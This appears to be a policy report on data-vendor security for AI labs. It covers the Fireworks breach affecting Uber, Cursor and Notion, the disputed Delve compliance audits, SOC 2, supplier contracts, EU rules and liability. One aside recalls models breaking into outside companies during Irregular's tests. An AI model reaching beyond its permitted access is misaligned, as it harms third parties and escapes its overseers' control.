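Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), the intruder used them to read settings that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, including keys to other services. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models. On November 9 it reported that the intruder had also reached billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

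The same bulletin disclosed a second incident. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 23 attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own program on the machines. This exposed more customer data. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the total at tens of thousands of files. As with LiteLLM, the attackers got in through a supplier that the customers hadn't chosen.

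Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that victims can be billed more than $100,000 for a single day. Fireworks hasn't explained how the group first got credentials, and no company has confirmed that one intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

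### How close this is to outsourced training

The exposed data was used for both training and running models. Cursor had shared records that it was allowed to train on. Notion had sent chats for a model to classify, which counts as running a model. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* that the attackers also got data that some Notion customers had volunteered for training experiments. Uber's driver's license data could have served either purpose.

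The leak seems to have come from stored files rather than live requests. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks says its services for running models keep no data by default, and that it has found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from them. The company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

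Unlike Mercor and Scale AI, which sell human judgment, Fireworks sells computing and software and has no large group of contractors whose passports it must store. Cursor's case still closely resembles outsourced training, because a lab that gives a data vendor a key to a folder of training material runs the same risk.

### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

Uber built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use and put drivers' license details in it. On October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials for that environment to read the data, and Uber's alerts didn't fire. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) describes the target as Uber's account with Fireworks, which would mean Fireworks designed more of the system. Both descriptions draw on Uber's notices to state authorities and may refer to the same storage.

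An attacker with valid credentials can look like the vendor doing its job. The attacker wouldn't trigger an alarm for failed logins, but might trigger one for unusual volume. If Fireworks normally read 200 records a day, copying 7,870 in one day would be about forty times the usual amount. But a training job often reads a whole dataset at once, so theft and ordinary use can produce the same traffic.

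An earlier warning would probably have helped more. Fireworks found the misuse a day before the attacker read Uber's data, but didn't tell Uber until October 9. Uber cut its data connections the same day. If Fireworks had warned every customer on October 6 that its credentials might not be safe, Uber could probably have prevented the theft. Fireworks may have needed those three days to work out who was at risk, and a vendor has reason not to alarm 10,000 customers before it is sure.

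The drivers bear most of the risk, and they had no say in either company's design. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counts about 7,870 people in notices from three states and notes that Uber hasn't given a total. Uber says it has found no misuse so far, and it is offering free credit monitoring.

### Cursor: a narrow key and leftover passwords

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket (an online folder) that held records of Cursor's coding agents at work. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker copied the records. Most were from 2025, and all came from users who hadn't turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.

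Parts of this design were careful. The key was read-only, and the bucket was separate from Cursor's production systems. Fewer than 0.05% of users had records in the stolen data. However, a few records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into other software that Cursor relied on and found archived source code, customer support messages, and passwords and keys that users had sent to the support team.

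On October 29 the attacker used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons. The malware carried Anthropic's name, though Anthropic had made no mistake. It stayed in the marketplace for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

The losses therefore spread from a vendor to its customer and then to the customer's users. Cursor disclosed the incident in unusual detail and accepted that it involved data Cursor had shared, credentials it had issued and systems it ran. Cursor also suffered considerable losses itself, since it disabled services well beyond what the evidence required, replaced every credential used in its internal systems, redeployed its production infrastructure and hired outside investigators.

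### Notion: a promise to keep nothing

Notion used Fireworks to sort its users' AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use AI. Notion decided to send the chats, and Fireworks stored them on its own systems. The exposed chats came from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that for the vast majority of these workspaces, nothing in the data apart from the text itself identified the writer or the company. This would have made the chats less useful to a thief, but Cornelißen points out that it is little comfort to someone who had pasted in a client's name or a password. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) says Notion later reported that third-party API keys were also exposed.

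Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from retaining the conversations. EconoTimes' *Fireworks' Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* reports that Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, responded that the account-wide zero-data-retention setting is off by default. She said that turning it on doesn't erase files from earlier batch jobs (requests that a customer uploads in bulk), and that customers have to delete those files themselves. While the setting is on, it blocks batch jobs because they need stored files.

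Both companies could be telling the truth. If Notion ran Insights through batch jobs, its contract promised something the service couldn't do, and nobody at either company noticed. This resembles the confusion over internet access at Irregular. Notion could have tested the promise by checking for stored files after a job finished. It deleted all its data from Fireworks' system on November 4, so it could presumably have deleted it earlier.

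Fireworks first told Notion about a leak on November 2, nine days after the second intrusion and 27 days after Fireworks had discovered the first. Notion disconnected by the next morning, and on November 9 it contacted the owners of the affected workspaces. According to user comments that Cornelißen cites, the people who had written the chats didn't automatically hear about the leak.

### Why a customer may also protect too little

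A customer can have too little reason to protect its own users, just as labs had little reason to protect the outside companies that models broke into during Irregular's tests. Suppose a company like Uber gives a vendor the license details of 8,000 drivers, and there is a 5% chance each year that they are stolen. A theft would cost each driver $200 in fraud and wasted time, and cost the company $50 per driver for notices and credit monitoring. Preventing it would save the drivers an average of $80,000 a year and the company $20,000. If protection costs $50,000 a year, the company has no financial reason to buy it, even though it would save $100,000 a year in total.

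Uber might have underprotected its drivers' data for this reason, or it might have set up an alert badly and never tested it. The public record doesn't show which, though a company that had decided to save money would have had little reason to install alerts.

A simple mistake explains Cursor's case better than misaligned incentives do. Searching records for passwords is cheap, and the few that Cursor missed did it serious harm. Notion, too, had tried to protect its users by negotiating a ban on retention, but apparently didn't check that Fireworks was obeying it. Misaligned incentives can explain why a vendor refuses to spend $6 million on separate systems, but they don't easily explain mistakes that would have cost little to fix and that hurt the company making them.

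The customers' designs also couldn't make up for the vendor's handling of keys. Uber and Cursor each had their own storage, much as in a separated architecture, but Fireworks held keys for many customers, and an intruder with its internal credentials could read several customers' keys at once. A lab that insists on separate storage should therefore also ask where the vendor keeps the keys. Contract theory's point about double moral hazard, that both sides need a reason to be careful, applies here even if neither side was acting strategically.

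Fireworks has lost some business. Uber cut its data connections to Fireworks, and Cursor and Notion stopped running models through it. But its backers valued it at $17.5 billion in July, and by November 10 it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Claims Journal. Mercor's completed funding round is stronger evidence that a vendor can survive a breach, because the Fireworks talks may have begun before investors knew how much had leaked.

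### What a customer can limit by itself

A customer can share less with the vendor, or issue keys that grant less access, without the vendor's consent. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each precaution would have helped.

| Precaution | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that expire quickly and work only from the vendor's network | Possibly decisive | Possibly decisive | Little help, since Fireworks stored the chats |
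| Sharing less data and deleting it sooner | Helpful if the work didn't need real licenses | Helpful, since most records were from 2025 | Very helpful |
| Removing credentials from records | No help | Would have stopped the spread to other systems | Helpful to users who had pasted in passwords |
| A faster cut-off | Too late without an earlier warning | Might have limited the later damage | Too late without an earlier warning |

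A narrow key gives read-only access to one folder and expires after a set time. If the attacker copied Uber's key by October 6, nightly expiry might have made it useless on October 7. But an intruder who still controls the vendor's systems can take the replacement key. Cursor has since restricted keys to the vendor's network where it can, but this would do little against someone working from inside Fireworks, as the attackers were on October 24.

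Some cloud services don't let customers limit what a key can do. Scott Piper of the security firm Wiz reviewed six smaller cloud providers and found, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec, that only three let a customer restrict a key to reading or to a single bucket, and only two keep logs of who accessed the data. A customer that wants these controls has to check for them before choosing where to store its files.

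Sending less data is more reliable because it limits the damage however the attacker gets in. The first Notion dataset that Fireworks reported stolen contained only synthetic test data, and its loss harmed no Notion customer. An image model for reading driver's licenses could similarly be trained on invented ones, though it would probably need some real examples to handle bad photographs. Deleting old records is easier still. Cursor's old records were useful for historical analysis, but Cursor could have given Fireworks one batch at a time and removed each when the job was done.

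Removing every credential from a large set of records is difficult. If 1% of a million records contain a password or key, and a scanner finds 99% of those, 100 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Scanners are especially likely to miss keys without a recognizable format. It therefore also helps to make old credentials useless. A key that an agent recorded in December 2025 would have been about ten months old when the attacker found it. If the company replaced its keys every three months, the key would no longer have worked.

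Uber and Notion both disconnected within a day of hearing from Fireworks, so slow reactions weren't their main problem. A contract could require the vendor to warn customers as soon as it suspects someone has stolen its credentials, rather than once it knows whose data is missing. Rehearsing disconnecting from the vendor is still worthwhile because it shows which keys the vendor holds and which features stop working without them. Notion had to switch off Insights during its investigation, and Cursor temporarily disabled far more than it needed to.

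## Audit rights and security certificates

A lab that can't see inside a vendor's systems can ask for a security certificate or for the right to audit those systems. The company behind LiteLLM, the software library through which attackers reached Mercor, had two common certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. It obtained them through Delve, a compliance startup that a whistleblower accused in March 2026 of fabricating evidence. The certificates covered LiteLLM's company, not Mercor, but data vendors offer labs the same kind of certificates.

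### The accusations against Delve

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) was written anonymously by someone who worked for one of Delve's customers and compared notes with employees of others. The article alleges that Delve gave customers ready-made records of board meetings and tests that never took place, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent more than 99% of its recent clients to two audit firms that signed whatever they received. The article was online by March 19, five days before the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared.

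DeepDelver's company could publish a security web page before it had done any compliance work. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired specialists) and data-recovery drills, neither of which had happened. Delve first asked for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. The whole fee would have paid the testers only $30 an hour, a quarter of what recruiters advertise for software engineers who train AI models. DeepDelver concedes that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because nobody had time to rewrite them. If this account is right, Delve and its customer both gained from a quick certificate, while anyone who relied on it bore the risk.

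According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, all with the same typo. Templates could explain much of the shared wording, but not why auditors reached the same results at hundreds of different companies.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says it doesn't issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the supposedly fake evidence was standard templates. Delve is right that only an accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, but that doesn't show whether the accountants tested anything.

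DeepDelver later published a video and Slack messages as further evidence, according to TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'*. By then LiteLLM had publicly ended its relationship with Delve, as Tech and Business' *Delve Whistleblower Returns With Alleged Receipts on 'Fake Compliance'* reports. Delve has left the startup program Y Combinator, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Two Mercor contractors are suing Delve over the breach. No court is publicly known to have decided whether Delve's evidence was fake.

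### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, written under the standards of the American Institute of CPAs. The company first describes its system and what it has promised customers. The auditor then judges whether the controls provide "reasonable assurance that its service commitments and system requirements were achieved", to use the wording of a report on Google's cloud platform (Google, 2024). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy.

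A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose a vendor promises to close a contractor's account within a day of the contractor leaving. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the vendor has a sensible procedure. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 of the year's 1,000 departures and look up when each account closed. If the vendor had left 2% of the accounts open, the sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one.

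ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security risks. A certificate covers only the part of the business that the company chooses to have assessed.

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for finding faults may lose clients to a more lenient one. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the SOC 2 audit market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. RISCPoint sells compliance services and has a reason to criticize cheaper competitors, but the auditors' conflict of interest exists regardless.

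A lab can seldom learn from a SOC 2 report, even an accurate one, whether a vendor keeps the lab's data apart from a competitor's. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to restrict access but don't prescribe an architecture. A vendor could keep five labs' work in one database, show that lab A's contractors can't open lab B's files, and pass. An ordinary access test doesn't measure what an intruder with an administrator's key could read. The vendor may also exclude its own suppliers, such as a cloud host, from the auditor's work.

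A lab could make the report more useful by having the vendor promise in the system description that no single credential can open two customers' files. The auditor judges the controls against the vendor's commitments, so this promise would give the auditor something specific to test.

Reports can also be out of date. A Type 2 report covering 2025 might arrive in February 2026 and remain the vendor's latest for a year. Mercor's annualized revenue roughly quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026, so by then a report on its 2025 systems could have described a very different company.

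Even a certificate based on a proper audit might not have stopped the LiteLLM attack. A careful auditor might have objected to letting a security scanner read the passwords used to publish the software, but running a scanner normally counts in a company's favor. The audit may also have covered only the company's paid service, not the free library that programmers download.

### What labs ask of suppliers in public

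Most signed contracts between labs and data vendors are secret, so outsiders don't know what Mercor or Scale AI agreed to. Several labs publish standard terms for suppliers, though a large vendor may be able to negotiate changes to them. The table compares OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) and Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024).

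| Term | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating customers' data | "Logically separate" from all other customers' data | Separate rooms and networks for some office-based work | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO 27001, and penetration tests for online services | Yearly penetration test | Yearly penetration test |
| The lab's own inspection | Records and facilities, on reasonable notice | One audit a year on personal information, plus penetration tests | Finished work only |
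| Logs | Available on request; intrusion logs kept for a year | Access logs kept for 90 days | Access logs kept for 90 days |
| Deadline for repairing serious flaws | 60 days, or an explanation of the remaining risk | 90 days | 90 days |
| Changes to the architecture | Advance notice of material changes | No general duty to give notice | No general duty to give notice |
| Subcontractors | Security assessment by the supplier; names of critical ones on request | Google's prior authorization | Anthropic's prior consent |

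OpenAI's terms come closest to addressing shared architecture, but permission settings in a common database could count as logical separation, so a supplier could follow the terms and still run a shared architecture. The supplier also only has to give OpenAI advance notice of a new architecture, whereas it needs OpenAI's written consent before it weakens its disaster-recovery plans.

Google's right to a yearly audit covers the protection of personal information, which would not include most project instructions. Its penetration tests and written assessments also cover confidential material. Its strictest rules apply when at least 15 of a supplier's staff work from the supplier's premises and use systems that Google provides. Those staff must work in a "clean room" without phones or bags, separate even from the supplier's other Google projects, and Google may inspect the room at random. These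 rules would not apply to a data vendor whose contractors work from home on the vendor's own platform.

The "Records and Audit Rights" clause in Anthropic's agreement lets Anthropic examine only the finished work. Much of the security attachment matches Google's addendum word for word. At one point it refers to "Your production servers", although Anthropic's text otherwise calls the supplier "Contractor". The attachment omits Google's audit section. Anthropic can still request information before signing and suspend a contractor that breaks the rules, and its private contracts may contain more. The practices it asked outside testers to adopt in August 2026 are much more specific.

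Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires suppliers to confirm their own compliance every year. Those in riskier categories also need an independent assessment or a certificate such as ISO 27001. Microsoft's purchasing software blocks a new engagement unless the supplier's status is green. The guide treats freelancers as subcontractors and subcontractors as a high-risk factor, so a data vendor that uses freelancers and handles Microsoft's confidential files on its own systems would normally need an assessment or certificate. Under Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template* (2026), the assessor checks the supplier against Microsoft's own requirements, so the supplier has less room to choose easy ones than it would under SOC 2.

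Meta doesn't appear to publish comparable terms for suppliers. Its *Data Security Requirements* apply to developers whose apps use data from its platforms. Under these requirements, Meta treats an outside security certificate as helpful context for its own review.

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets stricter terms for subcontractors that provide professional services on the company's behalf. At least 15 days before storing customer data on its own systems, a subcontractor must provide a plan showing where the data will be stored and how it will move. Assigned staff may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's approval. The staffing rule would be expensive for a data vendor, since reusing experts across labs is a large part of its business. But a storage plan would cost little and would let the lab object before the vendor built anything.

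### A clause a lab could use

An audit clause for a data vendor should name the systems it covers, including the lab's files and backups, the login system, the store of access keys, contractors' identity records, and the chat tools where staff discuss projects. The lab also needs permission to run tests. Hex's *Supplier Security Requirements Addendum* (2025), for example, lets the software company or its delegate periodically test a supplier's security.

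How much notice the lab gives before an audit should depend on how quickly the vendor could hide a fault. Ten business days' notice is harmless when the lab is checking whether customers have separate systems, because nobody can build those in two weeks. That much notice would defeat a check for publicly readable documents like Scale's, because an administrator can make them private by changing one setting. For faults that can be hidden that quickly, the lab needs the right to make unannounced remote checks.

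Inspectors should get read-only access to the vendor's settings or have the cloud host's software export them. DeepDelver describes an audit process that relied heavily on screenshots. The company under audit chooses the screenshots, and each shows one setting at one moment. The vendor should also keep logs long enough to investigate an old fault. The January break-in from Irregular's test environment went unnoticed for so long that a vendor keeping logs for only the 90-day minimum in Google's and Anthropic's terms could already have deleted the relevant ones.

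The audit clause should also cover subcontractors that hold the lab's data, with the same rights and repair deadlines. It can't sensibly cover the developers of every open-source library, but the vendor can list the libraries that run near confidential files and explain how it installs updates. That explanation would have shown a lab whether Mercor installed new versions of LiteLLM automatically.

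How often a lab needs to inspect its vendors depends on how many violations its inspectors catch. In the worked example, the chance of discovery needs to be 7% if a vendor that is caught loses everything. A lab whose inspectors missed half of the violations would reach that by inspecting one in seven of its vendors at random each year. With a smaller penalty, it would need to inspect more often. The lab should also be able to inspect after a breach or a major change to the architecture.

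A single repair deadline doesn't suit every fault. Sixty days may be reasonable for rebuilding a login system, but it is too long for responding to an attack like the one on LiteLLM, whose malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes. The contract could require the vendor to cancel exposed keys the same day, repair serious flaws within 15 days, and agree on a timetable for architectural changes. If the vendor missed a deadline, the lab could stop sending new material.

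The lab should normally pay for routine inspections, and the vendor should reimburse it if inspectors find a serious violation. This discourages the lab from ordering pointless audits and gives the vendor another reason to comply. OpenAI's *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023) is less favorable to the supplier, which must help with audits at no additional cost to OpenAI. When OpenAI is the vendor, the customer pays for an audit, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes such agreements.

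### EU rules for banks and personal data

Banks faced the same problem when they moved their systems to outside technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets detailed rules for financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers. It doesn't cover an AI lab buying training data, but the lab could copy its main provisions.

Article 28 keeps the financial firm fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it outsources work. The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and decide in advance, based on risk, which areas to audit and how often. If the technology is complex, the firm must verify that the auditors have the necessary skills. A lab could satisfy a similar rule by recording who its vendors are, what each one holds, and when someone last checked each vendor.

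Under Article 30, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract important work, and on what conditions. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm, an auditor it appoints and the public supervisor all get unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier has to cooperate with on-site inspections. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties may agree on another way to provide assurance.

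Article 29 deals with concentration, meaning too much dependence on one supplier. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, whether it already relies on that supplier for other important services, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make monitoring harder.

These questions cover one firm's dependence on a vendor. Each of five labs could conclude that it can manage without a shared vendor, and none would have considered the harm if all five lost their secrets at once. DORA handles that wider risk separately by letting EU supervisors designate critical technology suppliers and inspect them directly. The supervisors named the first 19 in November 2025. No comparable supervisor checks how data vendors protect the secrets of the labs they serve.

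The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies more broadly but covers only personal data. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28, the controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. Their contract must require the processor to provide evidence of compliance and allow audits, including inspections. The processor also needs the controller's written authorization before it brings in another processor, and it must bind that processor to the same data protection duties.

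OpenAI's 2023 addendum follows this model. It lets OpenAI audit a supplier when the law or a regulator requires it, or when OpenAI reasonably suspects a violation. OpenAI must normally give ten business days' notice, but not if it suspects a data breach. Suppliers must also give 30 days' notice of new subprocessors, and OpenAI may object.

Article 28 would have helped little with the losses that worried labs most after the Mercor breach, because grading rubrics and lists of a model's weaknesses usually aren't personal data. Contractors' passport scans are personal data, but the vendor will often be the controller of those records because it decides which documents to demand and why. In that case, Article 28 gives the lab no right to audit them, although data protection authorities can investigate the vendor. noyb has filed complaints against Scale to try to prompt such an investigation.

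### Whether audits happen and find faults

A right to inspect is useless if the customer never uses it. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* found that about one in seven businesses, and fewer than half of large ones, reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. AI labs probably do better than the average company, but none is known to have published the results of an audit of a data vendor.

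The earlier cases give some reason for doubt. Google's 2024 terms limit access to people with a legitimate need and require a second proof of identity. Almost a year after the terms took effect, anyone with a link could still open Google's confidential manuals at Scale. Google may have negotiated different terms with Scale, or audited Scale and missed the problem. Either way, journalists found the documents first. Notion apparently didn't check whether Fireworks was obeying its contract.

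Customers often accept a security report instead of auditing the supplier themselves. Google's addendum allows it to accept a SOC 2 or similar report from the past 12 months if an officer of the supplier certifies that there have been no known material changes. Large AI providers commonly use such reports to meet their own customers' GDPR audit rights, according to ConductAtlas. Relying on a report saves everyone money and is probably good enough for a routine supplier, but it is a poor substitute for an audit when the lab wants to know about separation, which the report may not cover.

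Better evidence that audits can find faults comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories by assigning the auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common pool and having some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less.

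Security is harder to measure than smoke, so the effect might be smaller for data vendors. But the experiment addressed the same conflict of interest that exists in SOC 2 audits. It also suggests that labs don't have to replace the whole auditing profession. They could choose the auditor themselves, pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and occasionally send a second team to repeat the audit.

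### Vendors' objections and joint audits

Vendors have good reason to resist inspections by individual labs. If OpenAI's inspectors examine a database that also holds Google's and Anthropic's projects, they may see information those companies are paying the vendor to keep confidential. An inspector with broad access is also one more person whose password an attacker could steal.

A vendor's objection that an inspection would expose other customers' work is strongest when those customers share an architecture. A vendor with separate systems could show each lab its own storage, credentials and logs without revealing much about the others. The objection therefore suggests that the vendor's customers share systems.

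Audit reports can leak too. DeepDelver's investigation began after hundreds of Delve's customers received an email saying that their audit reports had been in a publicly accessible Google spreadsheet. A detailed report on a data vendor would list the vendor's weaknesses and the locations of its valuable files. The vendor could reduce this risk by letting the lab read the full report on a controlled system and releasing only a summary.

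Vendors also complain about the work audits create for them. Suppose an audit takes four inspectors ten days at $2,000 a day each, and requires two weeks of work from each of three vendor engineers. Five labs auditing separately would spend $400,000 and use 30 weeks of engineers' time. A joint audit for all five would cost $80,000 and use six weeks of engineers' time. The actual saving would be smaller, because the joint team would have more to examine.

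A joint audit by an independent firm would answer most of these objections. The labs would agree on the tests, and the firm would sign confidentiality agreements with the vendor and every lab. Each lab would receive the findings about its own data and the shared systems, without seeing a competitor's files. The labs could limit their discussions to security, because competition authorities might not want rivals to share prices and project plans.

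European financial firms already audit large cloud providers jointly through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. The EU rules that supplement DORA expressly allow pooled audits. They also allow certificates, but a firm may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical or important functions.

The labs would find it harder to fund a joint audit than to organize one, since each would prefer that the others pay. The vendor could collect the fee from all its customers in proportion to their spending, as long as the labs chose the auditor. If the labs all rely on one audit firm, they will all miss any fault it overlooks. Changing the firm every few years would help, as would letting any lab order a second inspection at its own expense.

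The joint auditor would be especially useful for contractors' records, because no single lab has much reason to pay for inspecting them. If the labs included those records in the joint audit, the cost to each would be small. Contractors can't demand the full report, so they would need at least a public summary to decide whether to hand over their passports.

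## Financial penalties, liability caps and who can collect

If an audit doesn't find a fault before an intruder does, the lab can usually recover from its vendor only what their contract allows. Contractors and outside companies aren't parties to that contract, so they depend on courts and regulators.

### How a contract divides the loss

Contracts for outsourced services usually cap liability, often at the fees of the previous 12 months. They also typically rule out claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. Nair quotes a contract for making barbecue sauce under which neither company could claim lost profits and each company's liability was capped at 24 months of revenue from the product.

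Customers with enough bargaining power negotiate exceptions to the liability cap. The contract may set a higher cap for data breaches, commonly a multiple of the yearly fees, and no cap for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). The vendor may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the customer. For example, if a contractor sued a lab over leaked records, the vendor would pay the lab's legal fees and any damages. An indemnity normally gives the contractor no new rights, and the lab still has to pay if the vendor can't.

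For smaller failures, a contract can reduce the vendor's fee. If a lab pays $5 million a year, a 10% reduction for one month is worth about $42,000. That might persuade a vendor to close old accounts on time, but not to rebuild its storage.

Suppose this lab loses $40 million in a breach, as in the earlier example with five labs. It spends $5 million on investigators, new keys and replacements for tests whose answers leaked. The other $35 million is profit lost to rivals that learn its methods. The table shows how much the lab recovers, and how much the vendor would save each year by separating the labs' systems if all five labs had the same terms. The vendor won't separate the systems unless that saving is at least $6 million.

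| Terms | Lab recovers, $ million | Share of its loss | Separation saves the vendor, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees, no lost profits | 5 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Cap of two years' fees for data breaches, no lost profits | 5 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Cap of two years' fees, lost profits included | 10 | 25% | 4 |
| Cap of four years' fees, lost profits included | 20 | 50% | 6 |
| No cap, lost profits included | 40 | 100% | 10 |

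The higher cap in the second row does not increase what the lab can recover, because the exclusion of lost profits has already removed most of the claim. A lab that negotiates only the cap may overestimate its protection.

Vendors have a fair reason to want liability caps. At a gross margin of 33%, roughly Mercor's, a $5 million contract earns the vendor $1.65 million. A 5% yearly chance of owing the lab $40 million has an expected cost of $2 million a year, more than the vendor's gross profit on the contract. If the vendor keeps its customers' systems separate, the chance of exposing this lab falls to 1%, and the expected cost of unlimited liability falls to $400,000. A vendor that has separated its customers can afford a much higher cap, so refusing to discuss one is weak evidence that a vendor hasn't separated them.

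### Why courts may refuse to enforce a penalty

A contract can also fix in advance what the vendor owes for a breach, which saves the lab from proving its loss. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts enforce a sum that is a reasonable estimate of the loss but may refuse to enforce one meant to punish. The traditional reason is that contract law compensates people for broken promises and leaves punishment to the state.

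American courts ask whether a sum fixed in the contract was reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. California presumes that a clause fixing damages in a commercial contract is valid unless the party challenging it shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. English courts have been somewhat more permissive since 2015. They accept a sum that protects a legitimate interest of the customer, even an interest that goes beyond compensation, unless it is out of all proportion to that interest.

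This rule can conflict with deterrence, because the less likely a vendor is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it, and a larger penalty looks more like punishment. In the earlier example, a penalty of $20 million per exposed lab is enough to make a solvent vendor separate its systems. That is half of each lab's loss, so a court could easily accept it as an estimate. But if the labs learned of only a quarter of intrusions, the penalty would have to be $80 million to have the same effect, which is twice the loss.

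Requiring a vendor to pay a large sum for failing an inspection is even harder to defend, because the failure may not have caused any loss yet. A lab could more safely ask for a refund of what it paid for security work the vendor didn't do. If it paid an extra $1 million for separate storage that the vendor never built, a refund of that $1 million is hard to call a penalty.

The value of a lab's secrets is also hard to estimate. A set of grading rubrics might cost $500,000 to write, while the experiments that showed which rubrics work might cost $20 million. The harm from a leak could be close to zero if no rival reads the rubrics or if rivals already use the same methods. The value of secrets also falls with time, as it had for the old Bard manuals at Scale AI. To prove a larger figure in court, the lab might have to show its training plans to the vendor's lawyers and experts, which it would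 hate to do.

Courts can award large sums for misused secrets when the facts are clearer. Law360's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge To $168M Trade Secret Award* reports that the US Supreme Court declined to review a $168 million judgment for Computer Sciences Corp. against Tata Consultancy Services. Computer Sciences could name the company that had misused its secrets. After a breach like Mercor's, the lab may never find out who bought the files, and the vendor it can sue hasn't profited from them.

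The difficulty of proof is one of the best arguments for fixing the sum in advance. The lab and vendor could record how they reached the sum and scale it to the material exposed, such as $1 million for one project's instructions and $10 million for a full set of rubrics and test results. Courts are more suspicious of a single large sum that applies to both trivial and serious failures.

### Clorox v. Cognizant

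A dispute outside AI shows how these clauses work after a very expensive breach. The cleaning products maker Clorox had hired the technology company Cognizant to run its help desk, which reset passwords for locked-out employees. In August 2023 attackers got into Clorox's network and severely disrupted its business. Clorox sued Cognizant in California in July 2025.

Clorox alleges that the attacker telephoned the help desk and asked for credentials. The attacker allegedly called twice, posing as the same employee, and on the second call complained of trouble connecting and got a password reset for Okta, the login service (Business Today, 2025). Clorox wrote in its complaint that "Cognizant is on tape handing over the keys", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). Clorox also accuses Cognizant of worsening the damage by mishandling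 the response.

Clorox puts its loss at about $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions in revenue lost when it couldn't ship its products. It also wants punitive damages, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*.

Cognizant replied that it didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity and had reasonably performed "a narrow scope of help desk services", according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). In a statement to Cyber Daily, it called Clorox's security system "inept". Both companies could be partly right. Even if the help desk gave away a password, a well-defended network should limit what an attacker can do with one employee's account. Cursor's customers suffered from a similar combination of failures. Fireworks exposed a key, and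 Cursor had left passwords in the records that key opened.

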